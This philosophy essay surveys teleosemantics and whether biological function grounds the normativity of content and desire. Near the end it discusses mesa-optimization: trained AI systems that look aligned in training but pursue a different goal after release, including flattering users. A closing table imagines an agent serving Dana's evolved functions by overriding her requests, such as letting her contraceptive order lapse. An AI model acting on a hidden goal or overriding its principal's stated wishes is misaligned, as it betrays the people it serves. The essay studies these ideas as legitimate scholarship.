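1. A state with content brings standards of correctness with it. A belief is true or false, and a person applies a concept correctly or incorrectly.
2. These standards involve a "should". If Joan takes a fox for a cat, she has judged as she should not have.
3. Teleosemantics derives the standards from what certain states and mechanisms are supposed to do.
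4. "Supposed to" either prescribes something or only reports a history of selection.
5. If it prescribes, teleosemantics relies on a norm that it has not explained, so it is not purely descriptive.
6. If it only reports, no "should" follows from it, so teleosemantics has not explained the standards.

Someone can accept that Joan's judgement is false without accepting that she should not have made it, though critics often treat the first two steps as one.

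The final step goes back to Saul Kripke's 1982 book on Wittgenstein. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, Kripke imagines a sceptic who doubts that any fact about a speaker gives her words their meaning. The sceptic requires that it follow from any such fact how she ought to apply the word. His main target is the view that meaning depends on dispositions, meaning what a speaker would say in various circumstances. Joan would call some small foxes cats at dusk. A careful theorist might consider only what she would say in daylight after a long look, and so pick out exactly the cats. But this would still describe only what Joan would do, and the sceptic asked what she should do. (Kripke's other argument, that a finite past fits more than one rule, concerns cases she has not met.)

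Teleosemantics appeals to what earlier states did and which of their effects selection favoured, instead of what Joan would do. This leaves room for error, which the crude causal theory did not. But the sceptic can repeat his complaint, because a history of selection only describes what happened. *Is meaning intrinsically normative?* (Jacob 2001) compares the complaint to the "naturalistic fallacy", G. E. Moore's name for the mistake of defining "good" in purely descriptive terms. If the complaint is sound, it counts equally against theories built on causes or learning. On Jacob's account, Kripke concluded that there are no facts about what words mean, and that to say someone means addition by "plus" is roughly to accept her as a reliable member of a community of people who add.

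### Whether a mistake involves a "should"

In 1989 Paul Boghossian gave a simple argument that meaning involves a "should". If "green" means green, then it is correct to apply "green" to a thing if and only if the thing is green. Boghossian inferred that a speaker *ought* to apply the word to a thing if and only if it is green. Nobody could literally comply, because nobody can apply the word to every green thing. Daniel Whiting therefore replaces "ought" with "may", so that speakers may call a thing green if and only if it is green.

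Opponents object to the inference. They accept that "green" applies correctly only to green things, but they think "correct" here just sorts applications into true and false ones. Lying seems to support this view. A liar knowingly applies words falsely. She may have done something wrong, but she has not broken a rule about what her words mean. Her lie can deceive people only because the words keep their usual meaning.

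Anyone who holds that meaning itself involves no "should" needs to explain why people so often think they ought to use words correctly. Jacob recounts Dretske's analogy with killing. Murder is wrong by definition, so it could not exist without legal or moral norms, whereas killing can be described in natural terms and happened before there were any laws. Killing often affects what people ought to do, but only in combination with norms from elsewhere. On this view, meaning is like killing. If the French word "chien" means dog, a person ought to apply it only to dogs *provided that she wants to communicate with French speakers*. Likewise, someone who wants to make a hut habitable ought to heat it, and the ought comes from what she wants.

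Several philosophers who want a naturalistic account of the mind take this route. Rey (2007), in *Resisting normativism in psychology*, opposes the claim that a theory of intentional states has to involve values foreign to the natural sciences. In his half of *Normativity and Judgement* (Papineau and Tanney 1999), Papineau similarly argues that the normativity of judgement is no problem for naturalism. David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson objected that the normativity of content could not come from biology, because biology is about facts, not prescriptions. Papineau agreed entirely, and he thinks teleosemantics should never have claimed to supply that normativity.

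The first of Jacob's two objections is that thinking is often involuntary. Someone who hears barking may be unable to help thinking that there is a dog in the street, so whether she applied the concept of a dog correctly can't depend on her goals. Even if she preferred false beliefs, her concept would still apply to dogs and nothing else. Dretske can agree with all of this, because he thinks the concept applies to dogs whatever she wants, and only the "ought" depends on her wants. Jacob's objection works only if correctness already includes an "ought", which is the point at issue.

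His second objection is that people who discover that a belief is false feel that they ought to give it up. If a belief were merely true or false, the discovery would give them no reason to do so. This is a better argument, but it seems to concern believing, not content. Joan can suppose for the sake of argument that there is a cat in the garden, and she is not at fault if there isn't one. Her supposition has the same content and truth condition as the belief. So any norm against holding false beliefs seems to come from what a belief is, not from the content it shares with a supposition.

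### Norms that nobody follows

In his own reply to Kripke, Jacob accepts that content is normative but thinks natural selection can explain the norm. He contrasts organs with planets and molecules. A planet that stopped gravitating towards the sun would no longer be a planet of the solar system, and a molecule may fall apart or become a different one if a bond breaks. But a heart that stops pumping is still a heart, and it is failing to do what it was selected to do. Jacob is willing to say that the heart "ought" to pump, but this "ought" doesn't depend on anyone's wants, and nobody can knowingly violate it.

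*Norms of Intentionality* develops a similar view using maps and plans. Joe draws a map of the city of Eugene from memory and gets some streets wrong. José, a city planner, draws a plan for changing Eugene. By coincidence the two sheets are exactly alike, and the streets Joe got wrong are the ones José wants to change. Joe's map is mistaken but José's plan is not, because the sheets have different purposes. The same is true of a list of files on Dana's desk. If the shared drive holds a file that the list omits, the list is wrong if it is an inventory, but if it records what the drive should contain after the clear-out, the file is a reason to change the drive.

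According to *Norms of Intentionality*, beliefs and desires differ in the same way, and each gets its content from a norm about what it ought to match. Nobody has to be guided by the norm. A map of Eugene ought to be accurate even though it doesn't try to match the city, and it would be silly to object that this holds only if the map can make itself accurate. This answers a serious objection to normative theories of content, which is that if people had to *follow* a norm to have thoughts with content, they would already need thoughts about the norm, which would need norms of their own, and so on.

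Jacob considers the objection that a standard is not a norm if it gives nobody a reason to do anything. He argues only that the idea of a norm without such reasons is coherent. Given two numbers, there is an answer that an adding machine ought to produce, though the machine has no wants and cannot consult the rule. He admits that the machine's norms may come from whoever built it, so he turns to organs, which nobody built.

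Karen Neander and Jacob seem to agree about every fact concerning the failing heart and to disagree about a word. Neander and other teleosemanticists usually say that functional norms are descriptive, so no "ought" follows from them alone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, when they call a function "normative" they generally mean only that an item can have the function without being able to perform it, so that malfunction is possible. Jacob says the failing heart is not doing what it "ought" to do, but he doesn't think this gives the patient, or anyone else, a reason to act. Verheggen (2011) similarly wonders whether people who think meaning's normativity is compatible with reducing meaning to natural facts understand "normativity" in the same way as people who think it isn't.

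Even if selection produces norms of some kind, they may not be the right kind for truth. Toribio (2008), in *Normativity*, discusses John Haugeland's attempt to show that neither biological nor social rules, as people usually understand them, provide a foundation for telling the truth. The useless alarm calls show why biological rules might not. A vervet monkey that gives ten false alarms for every true one may be doing exactly what selection favoured. Millikan's theory separates how a signal's producer behaves from what the signal corresponds to when its consumers succeed, so a teleosemanticist can say that the monkey is not malfunctioning and its call is still false. But truth and proper functioning are then different standards, and the theory needs an account of how one depends on the other.

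Hlobil's *Teleo-Inferentialism* tries to use biological function to account for the normativity of more sophisticated concepts. He holds that a concept's content depends on the norms for drawing inferences with it, and that those norms come from the proper working of people's innate capacities. He uses Kripke's sceptic as a test case. The proposal could suit a concept like *no longer needed*, which is easier to explain by what follows from it than by what causes it. But it depends heavily on "proper working", the kind of phrase the charge is about.

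### Biology without malfunction

In his book *Norms of Nature* (2001), Paul Davies denied that selection gives anything a job that it is supposed to do. *Norms of Nature*, Brandon's review of the book, sets out two of his arguments. In one, Davies accepts that ancestral hearts pumped blood and that selection favoured them because they did, but asks how it could follow that this heart is supposed to pump. A history of selection can't have expectations, but people can, and he suggests that after seeing many hearts pump, they expect the next one to pump and mistake their own expectation for a norm in nature.

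The other argument concerns which hearts have the function. Selection requires variation, so the general kind *heart* must include both hearts that pump well and hearts that do not. Selection favoured the ones that pump. Davies argues that the function therefore belongs only to the narrower kind, the hearts that can pump. A heart that can't pump doesn't belong to that kind, so it doesn't have the function and can't fail to perform it.

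A defender of selected effects can reply that membership in the relevant kind depends on descent, not success. If Dana copies a file and the copy is corrupted, it is still a copy of that file because of where it came from, even if nobody can open it. Likewise, a heart that cannot pump is still a heart because it developed from genes inherited from ancestors whose hearts pumped. This reply seems to answer Davies's second argument, but it doesn't answer his challenge, because the heart's origin is just another fact about it.

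Davies thinks biologists can manage with *systemic* functions, which Robert Cummins described in 1975. A part's systemic function is its contribution to a larger capacity of a system, as the heart contributes to moving nutrients around the body. On this view, biologists can explain why a species has kept hearts by treating the whole population as a system and selection as a process within it. Davies also points out that biologists have to identify what a part does now before they can investigate its past. If explorers found an entirely alien form of life and every specimen was malfunctioning, they could not identify the proper functions of its parts.

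This is true, but it concerns how people find out about functions, not what makes something a function. Neander, by contrast, argued in 1991 that biology requires a normative notion of proper function, and that this notion has to be historical. In *Functional analysis and the species design* (2017), she argued that physiologists also use such functions to explain how bodies and brains operate. She accepts that a selected function does not itself cause anything in the body, but thinks it can still have a significant role in those explanations.

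Bauer (2015), in *Normative Characterization in Biological and Cognitive Explanations*, points out a consequence of fully accepting Davies's position. Birds fly into windows because they misperceive glass as open space. If all talk of errors in biology is only figurative, then no bird has literally misperceived anything. Since a state that could not be wrong would not be a representation, animals would have no representations either. So Davies's position does not help a teleosemanticist, because it keeps normativity out of biology by rejecting the functions that teleosemantics needs.

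Bauer instead looks for natural norms in systems that correct themselves. Judging that something is wrong usually gives people a reason to put it right. A natural counterpart would be a system that can deviate from a certain state and has causes that return it to that state. This doesn't require a theory of function. A style of dress can persist because people copy it and react to those who do not, even if it serves no purpose. The same could be true of Dana's office, where colleagues restore deleted files and complain until she stops deleting them. But the proposal seems to need something extra for a heart that fails permanently, since nothing returns it to pumping. Selection might count as the correction, since it removes the genes behind bad hearts in later generations, but then the norm would again depend on the history of selection.

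### A failing heart and an emu's wing

An emu's wings cannot lift it off the ground, although its distant ancestors' wings could. A failing heart also doesn't do what ancestral hearts did, but people say that only the heart is malfunctioning. So "malfunction" must mean more than "no longer does what its ancestors did".

The accounts in the table differ on what it adds. To separate them further, suppose a poison in the water weakens every heart in a species at once.

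| What makes a failure a malfunction | One heart fails | An emu cannot fly | Every heart in the species fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection once favoured doing it | Malfunction | Malfunction | Malfunction |
| Selection favoured doing it recently | Malfunction | No malfunction | Malfunction |
| Most parts of this kind do it | Malfunction | No malfunction | No malfunction |
| Nothing does (Davies) | No malfunction | No malfunction | No malfunction |

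Only the account based on recent selection gives the verdicts most people would give. It adds the fact that selection still weeds out mutations that damage the heart but long ago stopped weeding out emus that cannot fly. Some philosophers prefer to treat abnormal functioning as whatever is statistically unusual. They can avoid the odd verdict about the poisoned species by including earlier generations when they work out what is usual, but then they also have to decide how far back to go.

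This seems to weaken both sides of the charge. Davies is wrong that "malfunction" reports nothing beyond people's expectations, because hearts and emu wings really do have different histories. But a biologist could describe that difference without mentioning what anything ought to do. If "malfunction" also contained an "ought", that "ought" should help distinguish the heart from the wing, and it doesn't appear to.

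Brandon would object that this gets the explanation backwards. The history is supposed to decide whether something has a function, but he thinks that in general people's judgement about whether it has a function decides which history counts. He is partly right. Theorists added the word "recent" because they already thought that an emu's wing was not defective. But chemists also began with samples that people already called water and then looked for what the samples had in common. The choice of samples reflected people's interest in drinking and washing, yet it is still a fact that water is H2O. The result must be able to correct some of the original judgements. If it turned out that selection was still maintaining the emu's wing for something such as balance or cooling, a wing that couldn't do it would be malfunctioning, whatever people had thought.

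### Functions and what is good for an organism

Nguyen, in *A Functional Naturalism*, accepts that functions are value-laden but holds that they are still natural. On his view, a part of an organism has the function of doing something only if doing it is, in itself, good for the organism. The heart's pumping is good for a person, but the noise it makes is neither good nor bad for her, so making noise is not its function. Nguyen concludes that, since biologists discover functions, some scientific facts are facts about value, and that naturalists should accept this.

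Nguyen defends the condition against some hard cases. A man whose torturers will never release him may be better off dead, yet his heart still has the function of pumping. Nguyen replies that staying alive is still *a* good for the man, even if other things outweigh it. In some species the adrenal glands produce a lethal quantity of hormones during mating, and he counts the help with reproduction as a good for the animal even though it dies. Worker honey bees are a harder case. A worker usually dies when she stings a mammal, and she rarely has offspring of her own, so although the sting protects the hive, it is a stretch to say that stinging is good for her.

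Nguyen also thinks that function does not require selection. He expects biologists to build a simple living cell from molecules, and he calls the first one Eve. One of Eve's parts takes in resources and uses them to keep the cell going. This part seems to have a function, since Eve would die without it, but Eve has no ancestors on which selection could have acted. The function might still come from her makers' intentions, as a watch's does, so Nguyen adds a case without those intentions. A blow to the head makes Alice, an expert, confuse that part with the one that stores information, but she can still assemble cells, and she makes an exact duplicate of Eve, called Steve. Nobody intended the part in Steve to use resources, and selection did not favour it for doing so, but it keeps Steve alive just as well.

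Nguyen emphasises that Eve will be a real case, unlike Swampman, because Papineau thinks that only actual counterexamples threaten a scientific reduction. But Eve's makers intend her parts to do what they do, so a defender of the selected-effect account can appeal to those intentions. Steve rules out that appeal, but his case depends on Alice's unlikely accident and so is less likely to become real. Cells like these would also have no beliefs or desires, so they would be evidence against the selected-effect account of function and only indirectly against a theory of content.

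By itself, Nguyen's condition doesn't distinguish the failing heart from the emu's wing. Flying would probably be good for an emu, but it isn't the wing's function. Nguyen suggests that a part has a function if it belongs to an organism and *regularly* benefits it, which excludes flight. But a heart that never worked has not regularly benefited anyone, so he would have to appeal to other hearts of the same kind. If Eve's makers botched the part that uses resources, there would be no other parts of its kind, and it's unclear what would make it defective.

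His view also need not conflict with a purely factual account of content. He leaves open what makes something good for an organism, and whether anything does. If being good for an organism consists in helping it survive and reproduce, biologists can describe it without appealing to an unexplained value, and "good" is no more of a problem than "function" was. If being good is a further property that no such description captures, a theory of content built on functions contains an unreduced evaluative term. Even then, the term would not prescribe anything. Nguyen quotes the philosopher Mark Bedau's remark that water is good for a plant, but not right or just for it.

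Garson and Papineau hold that a smoker's learned habit has the function of leading her to nicotine. If functions have to be good for the organism, as the value-laden view holds, the habit has no such function, and a theory that derives the content of desires from functions could not account for her obvious desire for nicotine. This gives teleosemanticists good reason to prefer the selected-effects view, on which a trait's function can be bad for the person who has the trait.

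### Who decides which effect counts

Cash's *The normativity problem* (2008) makes the same charge on different grounds. Teleosemantics needs functions definite enough to separate correct representation from misrepresentation. Cash argues that nobody can specify such functions without tacitly relying on human practices that already involve norms, especially the practice of giving people's beliefs and desires as *reasons* for what they do. For example, someone who says that the frog snapped at a pellet because it took the pellet for food is explaining the frog's behaviour much as she would explain Dana's. The frog's selection history includes catching small dark things, catching flies and getting fed, and "getting food" may seem the right description of the function because food would have been a good reason to snap.

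Cash concludes that content is irreducibly normative and exists only within human practices. He allows that natural selection can explain how these practices arose in a world that once had no people, and so no correct or incorrect thoughts. A naturalist who accepts this can explain where the norms came from but cannot state, in descriptive terms, what makes Dana's intention about one set of files rather than another.

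A weaker version of the argument does not involve norms. Perhaps investigators just pick whichever effect interests them. If so, content is not a natural fact, as Fodor objected about the frog. This objection affects some theories much more than others.

Theories based on systemic functions are the most open to the objection that functions depend on the investigator, who chooses which system and which of its capacities to study. Doctors use the heart's noise to make diagnoses, so in a study of diagnosis, making noise could count as one of the heart's functions. Davies limits this by requiring systems to be organised in levels, but Brandon notes that this still allows a great many functions.

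A selected-effect theory that adds nothing to the history of selection also lets an investigator's interests influence content, since that history contains a whole chain of effects. Neander's and Millikan's theories are less open to this influence, because each adopts one principle for picking an effect from the chain, and the investigator's interests play no further part. The frog's state is about small, dark, moving things on Neander's principle and about food on Millikan's, whoever is studying the frog. An investigator's interests could still affect which principle she adopts, and Neander defends hers partly by how well it suits scientists' explanations of vision. Papineau appeals to a system's specific function, which depends on where one system ends and another begins, and this leaves somewhat more to the investigator. Nanay has to choose the circumstances in which an effect would contribute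 to fitness.

Learning makes the problem more practical. Suppose that for five years Dana's manager praised her for deleting everything past a certain age. For the last three months, her colleagues have complained whenever she deleted something they needed, and the manager has said nothing. If "recent" covers five years, the function of her habit is mostly to remove files past that age. If it covers three months, the habit's function is to remove files that nobody needs. A company that wants to save on storage would have a motive to choose the longer period, and the lawyers would have a motive to choose the shorter one.

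The dependence on interests doesn't make the verdict prescriptive. Whether a town is "nearby" depends on how far the speaker is prepared to travel, but once that is settled, a map gives the answer and nobody is obliged to go there. The dependence does cause a problem for intent alignment, because if the company's developers choose the period, the agent will aim at something that is partly their choice, and it could miss what Dana wants even if they have made no factual error. Cash's stronger claim, that the choice has to rely on norms, would require showing that no descriptive principle gives definite enough contents. The disagreement between Neander and Millikan shows only that there are at least two such principles.

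### What each side rejects

| Position | Step in the charge it rejects | What its holders still have to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Dretske, Papineau | A mistake involves a "should" | Why people feel they ought to give up false beliefs |
| Neander | A mistake involves a "should" beyond what "malfunction" means | Which selected effect fixes content |
| Jacob, *Norms of Intentionality* | An "ought" that comes with a function is left unexplained | Why a standard that guides nobody is a norm |
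| Davies | Selection gives parts something they are supposed to do | How animals can misperceive |
| Nguyen | A value cannot be a natural fact | What being good for an organism consists in |
| Cash | None; he gives up deriving content from selection | What fixes content within human practices |

Surveying what biologists say about functions would not settle the dispute. Garson believes that biologists often use the word "function" in a way that implies norms, and that only selection can support this use. Chen (2024), in *Two dimensions of the biological function debate*, replies in effect that whether a philosopher's account fits statements like "the function of sperm is to inseminate an egg" is a separate question from whether those statements carry norms. In Chen's view, philosophers bring the question of norms to the debate, and it can't be settled by examining the statements themselves.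 Chen also thinks that biologists could express everything they know without the word "function".

It would be more useful to know whether physiologists would lose any explanations if they replaced "malfunctioning" with a plain description of what a part does and what similar parts do. Neander's 2017 argument implies that they would, and Davies's that they would not. It would also help to find out whether a person can apply a concept incorrectly, without frustrating any of her goals or breaking any moral or practical rule, and still have done something she ought not to have done. Such a case would support Kripke's demand. Lying does not qualify, and neither does Joan's glimpse of the fox if nothing depends on it.

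If the target is purely factual, a simpler test may be enough. One can replace "supposed to" with its definition wherever a theory uses it and see whether any verdict changes. Neander's definition mentions only ancestors, what their parts did and which genotypes selection favoured as a result. With that definition in her theory, a person who sees red in a colour illusion has still misrepresented what is in front of them. With a similar definition in Papineau's account of thirst, an agent that brings Dana hand sanitiser has still misinterpreted her. The expanded account doesn't imply that the agent ought to have brought her water, which would take a further premise about what an agent ought to do for its principal.

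## Do evolved desires aim at fitness or at the things people feel they want?

If thirst has the function of getting water into the body, an agent that brings Dana hand sanitiser has misinterpreted her. But drinking helped her ancestors only because it kept them alive, and staying alive affected later generations only because the survivors had children. Selection favoured thirst because of all these effects. A theory that equates a desire's content with the effect it was selected for therefore has to explain why Dana's thirst is a desire for water and not for descendants.

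### One desire, many selected effects

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a chain of effects, each of which a desire for food is supposed to bring about. The desire makes the body move, the person eats, her gut takes up nutrients, and her biological fitness increases. Each effect happens by way of the one before it.

The same is true of any trait that selection has favoured, not just desires. Selection favoured the new haemoglobin in Neander's antelopes for a whole chain of effects, from extra oxygen to more offspring. There is no answer to which effect it was *really* selected for, and learning more about antelopes wouldn't provide one, because the full history already includes all of them.

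This isn't a problem for haemoglobin, because a physiologist can list the effects. But people judge whether a desire is satisfied, and one effect can occur without the next. If Dana eats lunch and then throws it up, she has had the food she wanted but none of the nutrition.

In *Is Representation Rife?*, Papineau calls such a series a "concertina" of results. His example is the desire for sex, which has the functions of leading to sexual activity, to conception and to healthy offspring. He thinks people often want the sex and not the conception. He also explains that selection did not give our ancestors a single desire for reproductive success and leave them to work out how to achieve it, because most of them couldn't have identified the best means. Food, warmth and sex were easier to pursue, and they went together with reproductive success reasonably well.

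This explains well why desires would be for nearer things, but it doesn't show that they are. Someone who thought hunger was a desire for descendants could give the same account of how hunger spread.

### The function that belongs to the desire alone

Papineau picks one effect from the chain by borrowing an idea from Neander about malfunction. One function of the lungs is to supply the muscles with oxygen, but if a person's muscles are short of oxygen, her lungs may still be working properly, because her heart may be failing to pump the blood. But if her lungs fail to oxygenate the blood, they are malfunctioning. Oxygenating the blood is therefore the lungs' *specific function*, and Papineau takes a desire's satisfaction condition to be its specific function.

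This gives the expected result for thirst. Papineau says that his desire for water has done its job once the water is in his body, even if his stomach malfunctions and the water does him no good. Similarly, if a couple have sex and don't conceive, the cause may be a problem with their eggs or sperm and not with their desire.

The test is good at excluding the later effects in the chain, but it has trouble with the earlier ones. Suppose Dana is thirsty and goes to the tap, but the water is off. She gets no water, yet nothing is wrong with her thirst. Papineau writes that a lack of sexual activity implies that the desire for it is malfunctioning, but many people whose desire works properly have no partner. If we look for an effect whose absence always means that the desire is malfunctioning, we end up with something like making Dana inclined to do what she believes will get her water. That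 can't be what she wants, because her thirst would then be satisfied as soon as she set off for the tap.

Neander's more careful definition of specific function, which Papineau adopts, might help. A part's specific function is its immediate effect at the lowest level of description where the part appears as a single unit. The lungs oxygenate the blood by creating differences in air pressure, but those differences appear only when a physiologist divides the lungs into smaller parts, so the lungs' specific function is to oxygenate the blood. A defender could say that thirst appears as a unit alongside digestion and circulation, where its immediate effect is drinking. But thirst also appears as a unit when a psychologist divides decision-making into desires, beliefs and muscular control, and there its immediate effect is on what Dana decides to do.

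The standard approach identifies a desire's content with an effect that the desire has the function of producing. Schulte (2019), in *Naturalizing the content of desire*, calls this approach "deeply problematic" and proposes an alternative that he argues gives desires plausible and determinate contents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the same article when it says that specific functions may not fully remove the indeterminacy of content.

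Papineau concedes a related point in a note. If we treat a person's desire for sex as part of a larger system for producing conception, her beliefs about possible sexual partners become beliefs about possible co-conceivers. He concludes that to get determinate contents, we have to insist that only a state's place in a system of beliefs and desires matters. This restriction gives the right answer, but he offers little reason for it beyond the wish for determinate contents.

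A better reason may come from work on a different question, which is when a state that guides action counts as a representation at all. In *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, Ward (2026) argues that the state must be able to bring about an outcome through different behaviours. Someone who intends to get the last ingredient for dinner might go to a shop, ask a neighbour or look in the garden. A state that represents getting the ingredient explains how she can succeed in such different circumstances. By contrast, a nerve cell in the spinal cord that just makes a muscle contract is only a trigger, and describing it as giving a command explains nothing further.

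Ward's criterion concerns whether a state represents, but it also suggests which outcome a desire aims at in the chain that leads to descendants. People find many ways to have sex when circumstances change. If they have sex and don't conceive, the desire for sex does not lead them to try another way of conceiving, though a separate desire for children might. So their varied behaviour secures sex. Thirst is less clear. A person whose gut could not absorb water would presumably stay thirsty and keep drinking, which suggests that the outcome is water in the blood and not just in the stomach, but, as with sex, the outcome is not descendants.

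### The kimu

In Paul Pietroski's 1992 story of the kimu, what the creatures seem to want differs from what selection favoured. The kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives one of them a mechanism that produces a brain state, B, in response to red. Kimu that inherit the mechanism enjoy being in state B, so every morning they climb the nearest hill to see the sunrise or some red flowers. The mutation spreads only because the climb keeps them away from the snorf, which hunt kimu in the valley at that time.

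Pietroski thinks it is obvious that these kimu see red things as red and want to see more of them. He suggests that if someone planted a red flag in a crowd of snorf, the kimu would eagerly join them. Today's kimu may never have met a snorf and might not recognise one, so it is hard to believe that they have been thinking about snorf.

Millikan accepts the conclusion that Pietroski finds absurd. On her theory, B represents something like "fewer snorf this way", because that is what B had to correspond to when climbing hills helped the kimu. She thinks Pietroski confuses what a state represents with what causes it. Carolyn Price reaches a similar view by asking which desire would make sense of the behaviour. She argues that avoiding predators is a better reason to climb a hill every morning than seeing something red. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy responds that wanting to see red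 may be reason enough, and that scientists who study the brain may need contents that explain what an animal can detect, not contents that make its behaviour reasonable.

On Neander's theory, B means red because the kimu's visual system is sensitive to red and not to the absence of snorf. But her theory is about perception, so it doesn't determine what the kimu want.

Papineau replies that Pietroski's readers imagine more than the story contains. If B only sends the kimu away from danger, it seems natural to say that B represents safety. If the kimu had a general visual system that also helped them find apples or avoid blood, B would have to suit all those activities and might well represent red.

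| View | What B represents | What the kimu want | A kimu joins the snorf around a red flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pietroski | Red | To see something red | It gets what it wants |
| Millikan | Fewer snorf this way | Not to see red | It misrepresents the place as safer |
| Price | As for Millikan | To avoid the snorf | It fails to get what it wants |
| Neander | Red | Her theory doesn't cover this | It sees correctly |
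| Papineau | Safety, if B has only this use; perhaps red, if it has many | Depends in the same way | Depends in the same way |

Papineau is right that the answer depends on how the kimu's minds work, but the original story already includes some of the extra structure. The kimu enjoy being in state B, and they will seek out a sunrise, a flower or a flag. In Ward's terms, seeing red is the outcome they secure by different routes. They pursue red even when it doesn't lead to safety. Millikan could answer that this shows only which cue the kimu rely on, and that a creature can rely on a misleading cue for something else, so the kimu's behaviour alone doesn't refute her.

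### Sweeteners and contraception

People are sometimes in the position of the kimu with the flag. A taste for sweet things led our ancestors to calories, but an artificially sweetened drink tastes sweet and contains almost none. Contraception allows people to have sex without conceiving. In both cases people still seek the thing they feel they want, even when it no longer has the effects that explain why they want it.

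Whether people's use of contraception is evidence about what they desire depends partly on what a desire is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on desire distinguishes theories on which a desire disposes a person to act from those of Millikan and Papineau, on which producing action is its function. If a desire for sex is just a disposition to do what leads to sex, people's use of contraception nearly settles what they desire. If it is a state with a function, it may not dispose people to satisfy it. A critic could then say that couples who use contraception show only what motivates them, and that their desire is really for children but contraception stops it from performing its function.

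We can test this by looking at how people respond to information, because people act on a desire according to their beliefs about how to satisfy it. If Dana drank diet cola for the calories, she would lose interest on learning that it had hardly any. If a couple's desire for sex were a desire for children, they would see no point in sex on the pill once they learned that the pill works. Most people who learn these facts are not put off, and many choose the diet cola or the pill because of them. A critic might reply that the couple have a stronger desire not to have a child yet, but that would explain why they avoided sex, not why they had it and took precautions.

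So the evidence includes both what people do and how their beliefs affect it. It supports the view that desires aim at the things people feel they want rather than at reproduction, although it is weaker on the details. Calories can shape a preference without showing what the preference is for, as with the mice that came to prefer sugar water without tasting its sweetness.

Price's principle also implies that people want sex rather than children, although she uses it to argue that the kimu want safety rather than red. A desire for sex easily explains why people take a pill to avoid having children, which would be very hard to understand if they wanted children. We can't test the kimu by correcting their beliefs, because they have no beliefs about snorf. There may be no fact about whether they want red or safety. Bergman argues that a teleosemanticist can accept some indeterminacy of this kind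 without giving up the theory.

"What people feel they want" is also ambiguous. Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, distinguishes wanting something in a merely behavioural sense, which is being disposed to try to get it, from being genuinely attracted to it. People are usually attracted to sweet drinks and sex, but a person may take a bitter medicine every day and want it only in the behavioural sense. Heathwood draws the distinction to ask which desires matter to well-being, but it also matters to an agent that learns Dana's wants from her behaviour, since both kinds of wanting can produce the same choices.

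### Evolution and AI training

AI researchers discuss sweeteners and contraception as cases in which organisms carry out the adaptations that selection has left them with, even where those adaptations no longer increase their fitness. Eliezer Yudkowsky made this point in *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* (2007), following the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides. A taste for sugar and fat served people well when calories were scarce, and it persists where food is plentiful.

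Evan Hubinger and colleagues turned this into a warning about machine learning in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They call the standard that a training process selects for the *base objective*. Sometimes training produces a system that itself searches for ways to achieve a goal, which they call its *mesa-objective*. Humans are their main example from nature. Selection favoured fitness, but people plan to achieve other things, and few care how common their genes become. Hubinger and colleagues worry that a trained AI could likewise do well by the base objective during training while having a different goal, and that the difference would become apparent in new circumstances.

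Their explanation of the mismatch resembles Papineau's. A baby that cared only about its genes would have to work out that stubbing its toe was bad for its long-term reproductive prospects. Selection can much more easily produce a dislike of pain, which requires no such reasoning. The comparison is central to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which uses artificial sweeteners as one example.

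Critics think the analogy between evolution and AI training compares the wrong things. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), Quintin Pope argued that selection acts on genes, which specify a brain that then learns. He thinks training an AI is more like a person's learning over a lifetime than like the evolution of the species. Our ancestors' brains didn't reward them for caring about their genes, so it is unsurprising that people don't care about theirs. For Pope, the relevant question is whether people come to value what their brains reward, and he thinks they largely do. In a 2025 review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, the philosopher William MacAskill stressed that developers have much more control than evolution did. They can observe a system's behaviour in many situations they choose and give it much more detailed feedback than reproductive success provides.

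Pope's and MacAskill's arguments seem to be strong objections to using evolution to predict how often training will go wrong. But they are compatible with the claim that a process can favour one thing and produce a creature that wants another. One example is enough to establish that claim, and humans provide one if they really do want something other than fitness.

That proviso is a claim about content, and it conflicts with some historical theories. Suppose a goal's content were the last effect in the chain that selection or training favoured. An AI trained to get high ratings from users would then want high ratings by definition, however it behaved after release. If it began flattering people in ways they rated badly, it would count as pursuing the right goal incompetently. There would be no gap between base objective and mesa-objective, so an AI could never learn the wrong goal. Hubinger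 and colleagues therefore need a theory on which content can differ from what the process ultimately favoured. Papineau's specific functions would provide one, if they can pick out a single effect.

### Mistaken about one's own desires

Alignment researchers usually describe contraception as a case of humans pursuing a different goal from the one that selection favoured. But if function made fitness the content of desire, humans would, oddly, have the goal that selection favoured and be mistaken about what they wanted. A couple on the pill would unknowingly frustrate their own desire every time they had sex.

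People are sometimes wrong about what they want, and a theory of content should allow for this. Papineau's comparison with the discovery that water is H2O also allows people to be ignorant of what makes a state the desire it is. But if a chemist said that water was a substance found in no lake, river or tap, people would reasonably conclude that she was talking about something else. Similarly, if a theory implies that nearly everyone is wrong about what would satisfy nearly all of their desires, people could reasonably conclude that it describes something other than desire.

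The mistake would also spread to beliefs. On Papineau's theory, a belief's truth condition is whatever ensures that acting on it will satisfy the person's desires. Suppose Dana desired only descendants, and she goes to a drawer because she believes her contraceptive pills are in it. Finding the pills would not help her have descendants, so the pills being in the drawer could not be what makes her belief true. Her belief would instead be about some circumstance in which opening the drawer led to more children. Hardly any of her beliefs would be about what she thinks they are about, including her beliefs about her own desires.

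So a theory like Papineau's needs a rule that stops well short of fitness. Specific functions provide one, though they leave some uncertainty between neighbouring links in the chain, such as whether thirst is for drinking or for water in the blood. People can be unsure about that without being wrong about what they have wanted all their lives.

### An agent that served Dana's evolved functions

If Dana's agent tried to serve her evolved functions instead of the wants she feels, its actions would depend on which function in the chain it chose to serve.

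| Dana's request | Agent that serves what she feels she wants | Agent that serves the specific functions of her evolved desires | Agent that serves her survival and reproduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bring a diet drink | Brings it | Might bring one with sugar, since her taste for sweetness evolved to get her calories | Brings whichever is better for her health and fertility |
| Reorder her contraceptive pills | Reorders them | Has no objection, since the pills don't prevent sex | Lets the order lapse |
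| Clear the old files off the shared drive | Clears the files she has in mind | Has nothing to go on, unless tidiness wins her esteem | Does whatever best protects her income |

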